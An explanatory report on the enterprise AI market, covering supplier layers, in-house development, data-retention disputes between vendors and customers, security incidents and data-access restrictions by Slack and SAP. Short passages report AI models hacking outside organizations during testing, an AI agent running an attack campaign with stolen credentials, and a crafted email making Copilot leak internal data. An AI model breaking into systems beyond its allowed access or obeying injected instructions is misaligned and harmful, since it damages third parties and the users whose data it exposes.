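# Enterprise AI: established cloud providers, outside vendors and in-house development

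## What companies buy and what they build

Enterprise AI is artificial intelligence that organizations use in their work. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the term has mostly meant products built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarize, answer questions and produce code. A company can get these products from an established cloud or software firm that had large business customers before generative AI, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Salesforce or SAP. It can also go to a newer specialist, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, or build its own. Large companies often combine these options because an AI product has several layers and different firms sell them.

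### The layers under a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers staff questions from internal documents. An employee asks whether a customer who lives abroad can open a joint account. The program searches the bank's policy manuals for relevant passages, removes any the employee isn't allowed to see, and sends the question and the remaining passages to a language model. The model writes an answer, and the program shows it with links to the manuals.

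Suppliers meter this traffic in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. If the program sends 3,000 words and gets 300 back, it uses roughly 4,400 tokens. At 50,000 questions a day, the bank would pay for 220 million tokens daily.

In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the supply of such products into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, models and applications. The list is slightly different for the bank buying the product. It can rent chips and data centers together as computing, and the training data has already been used to build the model. But the bank also has to deal with the platform through which it reaches the model and the labor of fitting the finished product to its own business, which the economists do not count separately.

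Chips are the bottom layer. Gambacorta and Shreeti put Nvidia's share of the market for specialized AI chips above 90%. They attribute this partly to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, which makes it hard for customers to switch to other chips. A bank seldom needs to buy chips because it can rent them from a cloud provider, a firm that sells computing, storage and software services from its own data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had nearly three quarters of the cloud market.

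The model comes from a model developer, a firm that trains general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes GPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Customers send tokens to these models and get tokens back, without receiving a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Meta, the French firm Mistral and the Chinese firm DeepSeek have released open-weight models.

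The bank usually reaches a model through a model platform, a cloud service that offers models from several developers under one account. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI until 2026. Microsoft advertises more than 11,000 models and Google Cloud more than 200, though catalog size is a poor guide to what customers run. The platform's benefits to the bank are mostly administrative: access rights, encryption, logs and a single bill.

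Cloud platforms also offer models from their owners' competitors. Google, which develops Gemini, added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to its platform on September 1 (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). Exclusive arrangements have also weakened. In July 2025, Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote that OpenAI had to rely solely on Microsoft's cloud. By April 2026, Amazon was offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock, at first to a limited group, and it added GPT-6 Astra in September (Amazon, 2026).

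The application is the part that employees see. Microsoft sells Copilot inside its office software, and model developers also sell finished products. Lucy's *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers* (2026) describes ChatGPT for Financial Services, which connects GPT-6 Astra to company data from firms such as PitchBook. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, and that Anthropic says the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use it. Anthropic's figure is a seller's count of customers and would include a bank with only one small trial. Older software firms also supply applications. Google's offering includes agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) from Salesforce, ServiceNow, Workday and Box, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise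 play*.

Someone then has to make the application work in this particular bank, which means connecting it to the document stores, carrying over access rights, removing expired policies, and testing it on questions with known answers. The bank's own engineers may do this, or a consultancy such as Accenture or Deloitte, or the application's supplier. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, observe that companies often need such partners to turn models into real workflows. The work also exposes the bank's knowledge, and PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) describes a fear among banks that knowledge they share with model developers could help to train future competitors.

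In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) identified 1,246 AI suppliers in 32 economies. Far fewer firms, including the three big cloud providers, span most of the layers.

| Firm | Own chips | Rented computing | Own models | Model platform | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Bedrock | Quick, Connect |
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini, Gemma | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Workspace, Gemini Enterprise |
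| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | Phi, MAI | Foundry | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot |
| OpenAI | little outside business | little outside business | GPT | sells its own models directly | ChatGPT, Codex |
| Anthropic | little outside business | little outside business | Claude | sells its own models directly | Claude, Claude Code |

The cloud providers differ more than their rows in the table show. The analyst firm Constellation Research, in *Google Cloud, AWS, Microsoft Azure* (2026), rates Amazon strongest in infrastructure and weakest in applications, since it has no office suite or accounting software of its own to add AI to. Microsoft is the opposite, with an unmatched position in workplace software but less mature chips. Google has products at every level but does not have a strong position in back-office systems.

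*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) finds that the largest listed AI firms each worked in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. The paper used a language model to classify the business descriptions in American companies' annual filings. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lead in models but sell little computing to outsiders and are building up capacity through partnerships.

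### Four things called in-house AI

A bank that announces it has built its own AI may mean any of four things, which take business from quite different suppliers.

The most literal form of in-house development is training a model from scratch. The company gathers the data and trains a new model on thousands of chips. This replaces the outside model developer, but chip makers and cloud providers will probably sell more. Training a frontier model is too expensive for nearly every company. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, cites Meta's plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. A smaller model costs far less, but a bank with a collection of policy manuals has little reason to train even that. Cloud providers have more reason to train models because they can spread the cost over all their customers.

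Running an open-weight model is a smaller project. The bank downloads the weights and runs the model on its own servers or rented ones. It may also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on the bank's own examples. Azoulay and colleagues describe a cheap way to do this, low-rank adaptation, which avoids retraining the whole model. The developer of a closed model loses its fee per token, but a cloud provider often still supplies the chips. In December 2025 MSDynamicsWorld's *Azure Updates* reported that Microsoft had added the open-weight Mistral Large 3 to Foundry, alongside models from DeepSeek and OpenAI's own open-weight GPT OSS. A bank that switched from GPT to a DeepSeek model on Foundry could therefore still pay Microsoft for every answer.

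A company can also build an application on a rented model. JPMorgan Chase did something similar in 2024. According to an internal memo reported by Fortune (2024), the bank introduced LLM Suite, its "own version" of ChatGPT, to many employees in asset and wealth management and told them to think of it as a research analyst. It could summarize documents, help with writing and work through problems in spreadsheets. With this approach, the company owns the search, the access controls and the interface that employees use, and it can swap the model behind them. A vendor that would have sold it a finished assistant, perhaps Microsoft with Copilot, loses the sale. The company still pays the model developer and, in most cases, a cloud provider.

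The newest meaning is building software with a coding agent, an AI system that writes, tests and corrects code with little human help. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. The bank's engineers might use one to write a complaints tracker that the bank would otherwise have rented from a software firm. The tracker itself need not contain any AI. The software firm loses a subscription, and the agent's developer gains a customer. A cloud provider may gain as well. Amazon, for example, lets companies run Codex through Bedrock and count the usage toward their existing cloud spending commitments. The bank also has to maintain the tracker, which the software firm would otherwise have done.

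These overlap in practice, since a coding agent can write the assistant. But none of them frees a company from outside suppliers. Even a bank that ran an open-weight model on its own servers, with an application its own staff had written, would still have to buy the chips from another company. Replacing bought software with code from an agent can also raise a company's spending on AI while lowering its spending on software.

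### Who profits from the models

Much of the argument about enterprise AI concerns whether established vendors will capture the gains from models that other firms invented. The usual starting point is the work of the economist David Teece (1986), who asked why innovating firms so often fail to profit from their innovations. He answered that when imitation is easy, the money may go to the owners of "complementary assets", the other things needed to sell an invention, such as distribution, manufacturing, service and a trusted name.

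His best case is the CAT scanner, which he retells in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper. The British company EMI, better known for records, introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. The machine was more complex than anything hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already had sales forces, technicians and a reputation, and by 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979, the year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another firm.

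Comparing OpenAI or Anthropic to EMI, and Microsoft to General Electric, works only if Teece's three conditions hold. The invention has to be easy to copy. The complementary asset has to be scarce, because an inventor who can get the same service from many partners keeps the stronger bargaining position. And the market has to have settled on a dominant design, the basic form of the product that companies then compete to make more cheaply. Teece wrote that complementary assets "do not loom large" before that point.

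Azoulay and colleagues applied the theory to generative AI in 2024. They illustrate copying with Meta's Llama model, whose weights leaked onto the internet in March 2023. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models that startups and academic groups introduced were built on Llama or its direct descendants. They conclude that secrecy will not keep rivals out for long, but that control of complementary assets might. They name six such assets: computing, the capacity to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and the feedback that comes from having many users. They expected a concentrated market in which incumbents confine newcomers to the application layer.

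So far that last part looks wrong, if OpenAI and Anthropic count as newcomers, since both are at the frontier of model development. The paper is inconsistent about who counts as a newcomer and sometimes treats OpenAI as one of the leaders that others must overtake. Its list also mostly covers what a company needs to make and run a model. It barely mentions the assets an established vendor would bring to a sale, such as a bank's existing contracts, its stored files and the software its staff use every day.

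Teece's condition about scarcity holds for some assets here and not for others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell Claude, so no one of them controls Anthropic's route to business customers. Microsoft's place in the daily work of office staff is much harder to get elsewhere. Most leading models share an architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and which became famous through a product from a newcomer, OpenAI. The products that companies buy are much further from a dominant design than the architecture is, and on Teece's reasoning that leaves room for firms without the established firms' assets.

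Joshua Gans, an economist who has written a book on how complementary assets protect incumbents, doubts that anyone has yet identified which of these assets will matter for AI. His example is the internet. In the 1990s, regulators and Gans himself expected the telephone companies to win because they owned the lines into people's homes. Google won instead, by solving the biggest problem the internet had created, which was too much information. Gans thinks the winner in AI will be whoever solves its biggest problem, but he admits that he does not know what that is. One historical case is weak evidence for a rule, and this one can be used to identify the winner only afterward, though the case does show that people can be confident about the wrong bottleneck.

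The other large question is whether buyers will start making what they now buy. Economists treat this as a comparison between the cost of contracts and the cost of doing the work in-house. Cloud providers face the choice with models, while their customers face it mainly with applications. Teece warned inventors that a partner may learn to imitate their technology and then compete from a better position, and all three big cloud providers now train their own models while reselling those of others. The two questions are connected, because a bank that cancels Copilot and builds its own assistant on Bedrock moves some of its spending from one established vendor to another.

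At the start of 2026, large companies seemed to be moving toward buying assistants for managing internal knowledge. Wang and colleagues at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 senior executives at large companies. Companies had mostly built their own tools for this purpose, but many expected to move to packaged applications over time. They had also moved away from fine-tuning, toward writing better instructions and sending different tasks to different models. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, the sample was not random, and executives' expectations are weaker evidence than their actual purchases.

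## How trust in a supplier affects AI purchases

Before a large company can put customer data into an AI product, its security, legal and compliance teams have to approve both the supplier and the product, which often takes months. Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Enterprise*, lists data retention, access and audit policies as typical obstacles to adoption. For an established vendor, part of this work is already done.

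### What a bank checks

If a bank already rents computing from Amazon, its reviewers have assessed Amazon as a supplier, and much of that assessment still applies when the bank adds an Amazon AI service, such as an assistant that answers staff questions.

| Step | What the bank may already have from its cloud provider | What it has to check for each AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | Evidence on data centers, encryption and staff access | What the product can read, and what it can do without asking |
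| Certifications | Auditors' reports on the cloud services in use | Whether those reports cover the new product |
| Data location | A chosen region for stored files | Where the model runs, which may be somewhere else |
| Retention and training | Terms for files and databases | How long prompts and answers stay, who may read them, and whether they can train a model |
| Legal indemnity | Cover for claims about ordinary software | Cover for what the model writes, and its conditions |
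| Audit rights | A right to inspect the provider | Whether that right reaches the model developer behind the service |

Buying AI from a supplier that a company already trusts with its data saves work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* relays feedback from more than 100 customers that adding another "trusted data vendor" means telling all their own customers who the new vendor is, updating contracts, and meeting internal rules for storing and auditing sensitive data.

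Certifications are no longer much of an obstacle for the newer firms. Buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 Type II report, for which auditors test a supplier's controls, typically over six to twelve months. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists one that covers its programming interface (API) and its business versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic has one too, according to the online guide *Claude Enterprise Security 2026*. Anthropic offers API use without prompt storage only to some customers, after approval. The same guide wrongly describes this as the default for the enterprise API, which is a good reason for reviewers to work from the contract.

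Data location can be hard to control. OpenAI lets approved customers choose among ten regions for storage, but as of November 2026 it ran models inside the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. A British bank could store its data in Britain while OpenAI processed its questions elsewhere. Regional service also costs 10% more for eligible models released since March 5, 2026. Some combinations of model, speed and region aren't available, so the bank has to check the terms again whenever it changes models.

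Retention terms can differ between features of one product. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers can get zero data retention, a promise not to store their prompts and outputs after processing them. But if a bank uploads its policy manuals to OpenAI's "vector store", a searchable index of documents, they stay there until the bank deletes them, even with zero retention switched on. If the bank instead keeps the index on its own servers and sends only the relevant passages with each question, zero retention covers those passages. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements cover its API and products that run on a business API key, including Claude Code, but not beta products.

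The buyer's lawyers handle indemnity and audit rights. An indemnity is a supplier's promise to pay if, for example, a publisher sues the buyer over text the model wrote. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced such cover in the second half of 2023, with conditions, so buyers mostly compare the exclusions. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts for critical or important functions to let the firm and its regulators audit the supplier. Big cloud providers have already negotiated that clause with many banks, but it may be new to a young model developer.

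Buyers also have to vet an established vendor's own AI. A bank that has trusted Microsoft with its email for twenty years still has to check what Copilot can read, and whether an employee could use it to find a salary file that someone shared too widely.

### What executives said they prefer

The best-known figures on trust come from the Andreessen Horowitz survey of January 2026. Wang and colleagues report the answers of 100 executives, all vice presidents or above at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Every company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and 88% had more than $1 billion. Financial services made up 15% of the sample, the largest share of any industry named.

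An outside firm that connects clients with experts ran the survey and picked participants from its own database. It chose people whose companies were already deploying AI, and the authors warn that the results may over-represent advanced adopters. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way for a figure like 65%.

Some survey respondents said they preferred an established vendor's product when one was available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. The published results don't separate these reasons, so they don't show how much of the preference comes from trust. Contracts and integration can give Microsoft an advantage even with a buyer who trusts OpenAI just as much.

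About 80% were also comfortable having a model's developer host it for them directly, up from about 40% in March 2024. (The published sentence says "directly with enterprises", which must be a mistake for developers.) If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them held both views, because 65% and 80% add up to 45 points more than 100%.

These answers are consistent because being comfortable with a supplier means only that it meets a minimum standard, and a buyer can be comfortable with several suppliers but still prefer one. The questions also concern different layers. An executive may want Microsoft's assistant in Word because the documents are there, and also be happy for a software team to send its requests directly to Anthropic. The 65% also applies only where an established vendor offers a product.

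Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI and backs many young software companies, so it has an interest in reporting that large companies trust model developers. It gains nothing from reporting that 65% of them would rather buy from an incumbent, which makes that figure somewhat more believable. The rise from 40% to 80% is too large to be sampling noise, though a change in who answered could account for some of it. Both findings predate June 2026, when Anthropic gave its business customers a reason to reconsider.

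### The dispute over data retention

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and began keeping users' prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. Customers who objected could stay on older Claude models under their old terms.

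Anthropic argued that, for safety, it had to store traffic long enough to compare it across sessions and accounts. Someone who steals an employee's login could use Claude to attack a company, mapping the network in one session, writing code to exploit a flaw in another, and sorting stolen passwords in a third. Each request might pass for ordinary security work, and a system that checks requests one at a time and then discards them can't connect the three. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes a case of this general type from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions in an operation against roughly 50 organizations. There is good reason to compare requests over time, but the vendor doesn't necessarily have to be the one storing them.

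Some customers backed Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, and its June notice, reproduced in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, carried endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. But an adviser to companies, quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), described an "almost allergic reaction" and said that the industry had "totally rejected it". He spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic. Anthropic gave a milder account, saying that customers generally saw the point of retention but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it.

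Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models, citing the US government. Lutkus (2026) reports in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the 30-day rule still in force. For a bank that had already built on Fable 5, losing access for nearly three weeks may have been a more serious problem than the 30-day rule.

In July Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned companies that they pay for AI twice, "once with money, and again with something even more valuable". He meant the proprietary knowledge they have to reveal to make the model useful. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir gave a similar warning.

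Microsoft had a lot to gain from this. *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) reports that on Microsoft's earnings call at the end of that month, Nadella promoted its software that stores a customer's memory and context separately from any one model, so the customer can swap models freely. He predicted that buyers would choose vendors who could prove they weren't using company knowledge for their own benefit. He also said that one of Microsoft's own models, combined with its security software, had beaten Mythos at half the cost. Microsoft earns money even when customers use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, as long as they do so through Foundry. It would lose out if customers went directly to the developers, and his warning discourages them from doing so.

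OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission "and never will". These promises cover training but not storage, so a vendor could hold prompts for 30 days without breaking them. Customers can't easily verify either promise. Many security experts told Forlini that developers might also learn from how customers work without training on the content. That is possible, since OpenAI's documentation treats usage statistics separately from customer content, with looser rules on location. But this is a suspicion based on incentives, and a cloud provider that sells its own models has the same incentives.

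OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) that it would keep offering zero data retention with its most advanced models, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems check across related interactions for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the problem, while the customer gets the full alert and can investigate in its own records. The customer may choose to show OpenAI the content to appeal a decision. A second version would store the content at OpenAI, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

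OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the vendor to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He added that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it. A large bank has the staff for this work, but a firm with two security employees may not.

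OpenAI's promise also has limits, and is probably best described as zero retention by default for approved customers, with exceptions that OpenAI can invoke. In its November documentation, OpenAI reserved the right to exclude models from zero retention for particular customers after written notice. It may store content that its systems flag, and have people read it, when it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it has a legal duty to report.

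Anthropic revised its data retention policy within weeks, after customers objected. Its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, resembles OpenAI's. Customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys, and automated systems scan it, so no Anthropic employee has to review it. Warnings go directly to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company spent hundreds of hours working with customers on the design. Anthropic says it spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

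Wells Fargo's security chief, identified in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, said in Anthropic's announcement that the bank's logs would now stay in an environment the bank manages while Anthropic runs the detection. Large customers had enough bargaining power to change Anthropic's safety policy in about three months. The arrangement also benefits Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but a customer that keeps the data in its cloud account pays its cloud provider to store, read and move it.

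### The same model through a cloud platform

Anthropic's June rule covered Fable and Mythos on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as on Anthropic's own service, so a bank's contract with Amazon did not exempt it from the rule. The November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* says these policies "follow the model". It still gives 30-day retention as the default on every platform, including for Fable 5.2, which joined the list on November 9. Zero retention remains a temporary arrangement for eligible customers, and Anthropic can modify or withdraw it.

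The main change since October is that Anthropic now lets enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that this option began as a public beta on November 23. Who operates the safeguards depends on the platform. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates them and all the data stays inside its environment, according to Pogorelec. On Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic operates them. In each case, the warning sent to the customer's security team, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses.

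For a bank that has already approved Amazon, this is a substantial advantage of buying Claude there, because the bank gets Anthropic's model without having to trust Anthropic's staff or servers with the conversations. It still depends on Anthropic for the rules, as events in June showed. Microsoft's customers are still waiting, even though the company's chief executive had made control of data a selling point. As of late November, support for Foundry was "coming soon".

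### Have established vendors earned more trust?

Anthropic's security incidents in 2026 give a cautious buyer reasons to worry. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) recounts that in late March a misconfigured publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, and that five days later a routine update accidentally included the source code of Claude Code. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations. The victims were third parties, but the incidents would still concern a bank about to give an AI agent access to its own network.

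In October, the security startup Cathedral broke into Anthropic's business systems. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post. Working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then turned its AI agents on commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models.

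Anthropic says that the systems also held some customers' business contacts and basic account records, but that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic closed the route on the day of the report. Cathedral called the episode a wake-up call for American companies, while Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the program's rules.

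Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarm about AI security. It had raised $160 million, according to OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026). Alex Stamos, who reviewed the findings at the Post's request, judged that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. Stamos is security chief at Cognition, which builds on Anthropic's models and so has little reason to disparage Anthropic.

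In 2023 hackers linked to China read Microsoft-hosted email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They forged proof that they were legitimate users with a 2016 Microsoft signing key that the company should have retired years earlier. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government mailboxes. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The Board also found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, so established vendors are not all equally secure.

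Microsoft's security record since then is mixed. In January 2024 it disclosed that Russian state hackers had guessed the password of an old test account and read the email of some of its senior leaders. It later added that they had reached some of its source code. Microsoft responded to the Board by tying part of its executives' pay to security. In 2025 hackers, some of them linked to China, broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document software, on servers that customers ran themselves. That June, researchers showed that a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

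The comparison with Anthropic is unfair to Microsoft, which has held far more customer data for decades and attracts the world's most capable state hackers. Anthropic has had only a few years in which its security could fail, and the people who got in last October were researchers who reported themselves. Still, hackers have read Microsoft customers' correspondence, while Anthropic says Cathedral saw no customer conversations. These histories don't support the idea that a company's secrets are safer with an established vendor.

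Microsoft doesn't seem to have lost many AI customers over them, either. Microsoft 365 Copilot was still the leading chat product among large companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, less than two years after the Board's review. Executives who cite trust as a reason to buy from an incumbent probably mean that they know its contracts and its people, and that it already holds most of their data.

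## How control of data and work software favours established vendors

Most of the data that established vendors hold for a large company sits in a few programs. Customer records may be in Salesforce, accounts and stock in SAP, staff records in Workday, and email and documents in Microsoft 365. The first three are systems of record, which hold the authoritative version of the data. If a salesperson's spreadsheet shows a different contract price from Salesforce, the company uses the Salesforce price. An assistant that only answers questions can work from copies of the data, but an agent that completes tasks needs access to the systems themselves, on terms set by the vendors that own them.

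### What an agent needs

Suppose an account manager asks an agent to prepare a customer's contract renewal. The agent needs the signed contract, the support history and recent emails, not last year's draft with the wrong price. It needs the account manager's identity and permissions so that it can read only what she can. It needs write access to create a quote in the customer's record and send it for approval. It also has to log its actions so that someone can later find out which agent changed a price and for whom.

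Finding the right documents is difficult. Spataro (2026), a Microsoft executive, reports in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data, with 90 billion emails added every week. Spataro argues that access alone isn't enough, and that Microsoft's Work IQ software picks out what matters for a task better than "traditional APIs" can. This is a seller's claim about its own product. If it's true, Copilot would do better than an outside agent with full access to the same files, and Microsoft wouldn't have to block outside agents.

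### One renewal, three agents

Salesforce's own agents, sold as Agentforce, start from the customer's record, which shows the contract, the price and the open support cases. If an agent drafts a quote with a 12% discount and the company requires a manager's approval above 10%, the quote goes to the manager, just as it would if a salesperson had typed it. But the customer may have complained about the service in an email, which is stored outside Salesforce, in Outlook.

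Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, can find the complaint and the meeting where the team discussed it, but the contract record is in Salesforce, which Microsoft doesn't control. Copilot is an outside agent there, much as ChatGPT is.

An administrator has to do some work to connect Claude to Salesforce. daily.dev's *Connect Claude with Salesforce Hosted MCP Servers* describes three steps: switching on Salesforce's servers for outside agents, registering Claude as an external application, and pointing Claude at the servers. The registration uses OAuth, a sign-in method that gives a program limited access to an account without sharing its password.

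The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting AI models to other software. A server sends Claude a list of tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. Claude chooses one that searches records, sends it the customer's name and gets the contract back. It can then call another tool to create the quote. According to a developer's walkthrough, *Salesforce Headless! All agents, all access* (Conor, 2026), an agent can also trigger "flows", the automated procedures that a company has set up in Salesforce.

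According to CX Today's *Salesforce Expands Headless 360 to Enable Agentic CX*, an agent on the newest of these servers is subject to the user's permissions and the company's validation rules and automations. Claude's 12% discount would therefore go to the same manager. Claude needs a second connection, to Microsoft 365, for the emails, and a third if the team discussed the customer in Slack. Each system logs only what happened inside it, so an auditor has to match several logs to see everything that happened.

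An outside agent can already do much of what Salesforce's own agent does with Salesforce data, but Salesforce mostly controls how long that will last and at what price.

### Limits, fees and defaults

The dispute over Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, began on May 29, 2025. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) made the Slack Marketplace the only proper channel for selling apps built on Slack's interfaces, and tightened the rules on how outside apps store and use data. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the new terms prohibit bulk export, lasting copies or indexes, and use of the data in large language models. Slack also limited new commercial apps sold outside the Marketplace to one message-history request a minute, returning at most 15 messages. At that rate, an app would need more than a year to read ten million messages.

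The ban on indexes hurt Glean, which sells search across all of a company's tools. Glean copies material from each tool in advance and builds an index, so it can rank a Slack message against a PDF within a second or so. Without an index, it has to query Slack for every question and can rank only what Slack returns. Glean complained that customers could no longer add Slack data to their search index, according to The Star's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data, The Information reports* (2025).

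Salesforce gave data protection as its reason, saying that AI "raises critical considerations" about the handling of customer data. A critic quoted in CX Today's *Salesforce Blocks Competitors from Using Slack Data* called the move "a playbook designed to lock customers in". Keeping a second copy of every message does add risk, because the copy could be stolen and may retain messages that employees have deleted. But the messages belong to the customer, and Salesforce could have let each customer decide whether to take that risk. Salesforce also sells AI search in Slack, so the rule weakened a competitor.

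Slack has since let outside models access its data, on terms that it sets. It announced an MCP server in October 2025, and The Letter Two's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026) describes the later connection to Claude as opening the platform "without giving up control". Claude can look things up in Slack through an interface that Slack runs, but an app like Glean still can't keep an index of Slack data.

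SAP's restrictions go further. Its API policy of April 22, 2026 took effect immediately, according to Gartner's *First Take* (2026). The policy bars outside AI agents from calling SAP's interfaces to plan, select or carry out actions, and bars customers from extracting data on a large scale to non-SAP systems, unless they use a route that SAP endorses. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) says the policy also covers workarounds such as proxies and gateways. SAP set June 9 as the enforcement date. 虎嗅网's *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that a security patch then blocked calls that broke the rules, and that SAP began charging per call for its integration gateway, a fee that people in the industry nicknamed the "agent tax".

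SAP defends its API policy on technical grounds, arguing in an article it sponsored on VentureBeat that its interfaces were designed for ordinary transactions, such as fetching a sales order, and that agents use them differently. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reports that SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said the company has to start throttling an interface when "millions of calls" hit it. SAP (2026) also tells customers that they may keep using interfaces they built themselves, and published ones for their intended purpose. "It's not about shutting doors," an SAP expert said in a webinar that ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) summarizes for American customers.

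Heavy traffic is a good reason to limit the number of calls from any agent. It is a weaker reason to treat an outside agent differently from SAP's own assistant, Joule, when both make the same number of calls, though SAP can tune Joule to make fewer. According to CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*, the German-speaking user group DSAG asked for contracts that include limits customers can see, time to adapt and protection for existing connections. Forrester is more worried about the price from 2027, which SAP had not announced.

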